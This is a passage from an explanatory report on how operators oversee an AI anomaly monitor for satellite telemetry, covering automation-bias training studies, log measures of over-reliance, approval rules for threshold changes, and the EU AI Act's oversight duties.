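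In 2025, Helmsauer and colleagues were planning a second copy of the whole system as the next step. The new version would run on live telemetry alongside the current one, and the team would compare their detections over the full range of parameters. If the new version did well, the team would switch to it and keep the old one as a backup. By the end of that year, this second workflow was still on the roadmap they showed in Darmstadt.

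The team should compare the old and new versions of the monitor alert by alert, because totals can hide differences. Suppose the old version gives 40 alerts in a month and the new one gives 25, with 20 in common. The total has fallen by 15, but the new version has dropped 20 alerts and added five. Each dropped alert was either a false alarm or a fault that the team would now miss. Checking all 25 differences at ten minutes each takes about four hours. The team should also run its recorded faults through both versions, because a quiet month may contain no real anomalies.

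Operators need to know when the monitor's version changes because their habits fit the old one. An engineer who has learned that the monitor always reports a stuck switch within a day will take a day without an alert to mean that the switches are working. The German team's plan to judge on-off flags over 24-hour windows, with a new window starting every eight hours, could make that assumption wrong. If the software still required three consecutive windows for high priority, the third would start 16 hours after the first instead of one hour after, and some alerts could be delayed until the next daily run.

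A useful update notice describes the practical effect of the change: "From Monday, alerts on on-off flags may arrive a day later. Short glitches may no longer appear." Engineers can't be expected to read a notice after every nightly retraining, so the team should save notices for changes in method, thresholds, coverage or suppression rules. The team should also mark each of these changes on the plots and start a new record of right and wrong alerts from that date. Engineers may keep their first impression of the monitor even after it changes, so an update that makes it worse at something should come with a short practice session as well as a notice.

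### Training for the monitor's failures

Warning people that software can fail has less effect than letting them experience a failure. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. All the participants heard that the aid could be wrong, but only some also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers measured how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants looked at.

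Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked significantly more, but still did not check everything they should have. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who followed it tended to be those who had checked least, although some who had checked too little did not follow it. The study had few participants, so its finding that such training helps is more reliable than its estimate of how much.

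Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a process simulation. The automation was fully reliable for some, missed faults for others, and gave wrong diagnoses to the rest. A week later, everybody faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. The training also produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test.

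So practising with a monitor that stays silent probably won't prepare telemetry engineers for an assistant that names the wrong cause. They need separate exercises for false alerts, missed faults and, if the software offers explanations, wrong explanations. The exercises also need repeating, though no study here shows how often.

Engineers can open the right plot and still follow a wrong alert. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that some people who followed wrong advice had not checked it fully. Others had looked at the contradictory data but discounted them or failed to take them in. An instructor should therefore ask engineers to say what the plot would look like if the alert were wrong, and then to compare that with what they see.

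Practice without the AI also keeps up the skills that Bainbridge expected to fade. New engineers could spend their first weeks with raw plots and limit checks, so that they know what ordinary telemetry looks like before software starts choosing plots for them. Experienced engineers need occasional simulator sessions in which they find, diagnose and recover from a fault with the monitor switched off. For a team of 14, four two-hour sessions a year take 112 hours of staff time, plus the time needed to prepare the cases.

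### Signs of trouble in the logs

Most of the evidence of over-reliance in service comes from records the software already keeps. Four measures are enough to start with.

| Measure | Warning pattern | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed causes that engineers accept | Nearly all, month after month | The assistant is nearly always right |
| Time spent on each alert | Falls steadily | The panel has improved, or the alerts are easier |
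| Alerts closed without opening a plot | The share grows | One plot settled a group of related alerts |
| Faults first found by other means | More than before | People are checking unflagged data more carefully |

The rate at which engineers accept the software's answers is of little use until the team knows how often those answers are right. If an assistant names the correct cause in 90 of 100 cases and engineers accept 99 of its answers, they have accepted at least nine wrong ones. If it is right in 99 cases, accepting 99 may be what the team wants. With a monitor that only flags novelties, careless engineers dismiss nearly every alert instead. In the invented two-year record, 180 of 200 alerts were false, so an engineer who closed every alert as normal without looking would be right 90 per cent of the time.

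Average inspection time can fall while operators remain just as careful, because the mix of alerts can change. Suppose easy alerts take two minutes to inspect and hard ones take ten. If the share of hard alerts drops from half to a quarter from one year to the next, the average falls from six minutes to four. Comparing times for the same kind of alert removes most of this effect, but an inspection will still be recorded as long if the operator leaves the screen open during a break.

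The number of alerts closed unread is easy to act on, but engineers who know that a manager watches it may distort it by opening each plot for a second before closing the alert. The measure works better as a reason to ask about a particular parameter than as a target for individual engineers.

The fourth measure comes closest to counting the monitor's misses, but a zero is reassuring only if someone was sampling unflagged data. Real faults are also so rare that a perfect record may mean little. ATHMoS's developers report that it detected all relevant anomalies, but according to a footnote on the poster by Helmsauer and colleagues, "there was one". A monitor that caught only 5 per cent of anomalies would have a one in 20 chance of the same record.

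None of the four is enough on its own to show over-reliance. If inspection times fall and engineers also start missing more of the test cases hidden in their review queue, harmless explanations become much less plausible.

### Who decides, and who answers for a mistake

A threshold change can hide faults for months, so one person who finds an alert annoying shouldn't be able to make it alone. A workable rule is to let controllers hold back expected alerts during a planned operation, with the hold expiring automatically when the operation ends. The engineer for a subsystem may propose a new threshold, which the person who maintains the monitor tests on stored data before a second engineer approves it. For the 20 parameters whose failure could end the mission, the head of the flight control team should also approve the change. The software should record the old value, the new value, the reason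 and the names of those involved. The full set of approvals should be required only for changes that make the monitor less sensitive, so that staff on a night shift can make it more sensitive without waiting for them.

An engineer who closes an alert is accountable for the reason they recorded, but not for everything that led to a mistaken closure. If a closed alert turns out to have been real, the team should reconstruct what the panel showed, how long the engineer had, and how many similar alerts had proved harmless. When nine alerts in ten are false, some sensible dismissals will turn out wrong. If the team punishes engineers for these, they will learn to open an investigation for every alert or leave the difficult ones for the next shift. The team should respond differently when an engineer knowingly closes alerts unread or changes a threshold without approval.

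The German centre has made it easy to report the software's errors. Engineers can post a screenshot and a short note about an unexpected detection or a missed anomaly on an internal wiki page. In regular meetings, the engineers describe their experiences, the developers report on changes they have tested, and the two groups decide together what to adopt.

This probably works better for the software's mistakes than for people's. An engineer will readily write that ATHMoS missed something, but may be slower to write "I closed a real alert because I was in a hurry" on a page the whole department reads. American aviation has a separate channel for reporting such mistakes, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, removes names from the reports, and has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within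 ten days. A satellite team is too small for anonymity because everybody knows who was on shift, so candid reporting there depends more on how managers respond to the first few reports.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An organisation that builds a monitor for its own control room can be both.

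The European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated with the 2026 amendments, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let them understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. It must also let them "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

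Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, an unofficial copy of the article, first requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures so that staff follow the instructions for use. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, report serious problems, suspend use if the system presents a risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

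Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider has the explicit duty about awareness, but the deployer controls the workload, the staffing and much of the training. The experiments support a further objection, since a provider might try to meet the awareness duty with an on-screen warning, which is close to what Bahner's less careful group received.

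Whether these duties apply to a telemetry monitor depends on what it protects. One way a monitor can be classed as high-risk is by being a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to draft guidelines, classes grid software as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check and merely enriches the operator's decision.

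Those two descriptions could easily fit the same product. The Commission excludes one system that warns of outages, partly because a wrong warning would not cause an outage. That reasoning covers false alarms but not missing alarms, which misled the operators in Ohio. The Commission also treats the warning as one precaution among several, which is true only while the other precautions work and people use them.

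The second route covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* lists detecting abnormal behaviour that could lead to harm as a safety function. It gives the example of software that predicts runaway pressure in industrial equipment and triggers a shutdown. Hospital software that flags dangerous heart rhythms will usually qualify as a medical device that needs such an assessment.

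Neither route explicitly mentions spacecraft operations, so a monitor such as ATHMoS, which checks the health of a research satellite, is probably outside both. A satellite that carries a public communications network may count as critical digital infrastructure, which makes its monitor harder to classify.

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the two articles' duties without changing them. They will apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Routine retraining probably does not count as a significant design change, but a new detection method might.

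The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Teams preparing for Article 14 therefore have no finished European standard for human oversight to follow.

The duty in Article 4 already applies to ordinary monitors, including those for satellites. Since February 2025, it has required organisations that provide or use AI to attend to their staff's AI literacy. The July amendment softened this duty, so organisations must now take measures to support that literacy, taking into account people's experience and the setting in which they use the system, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.
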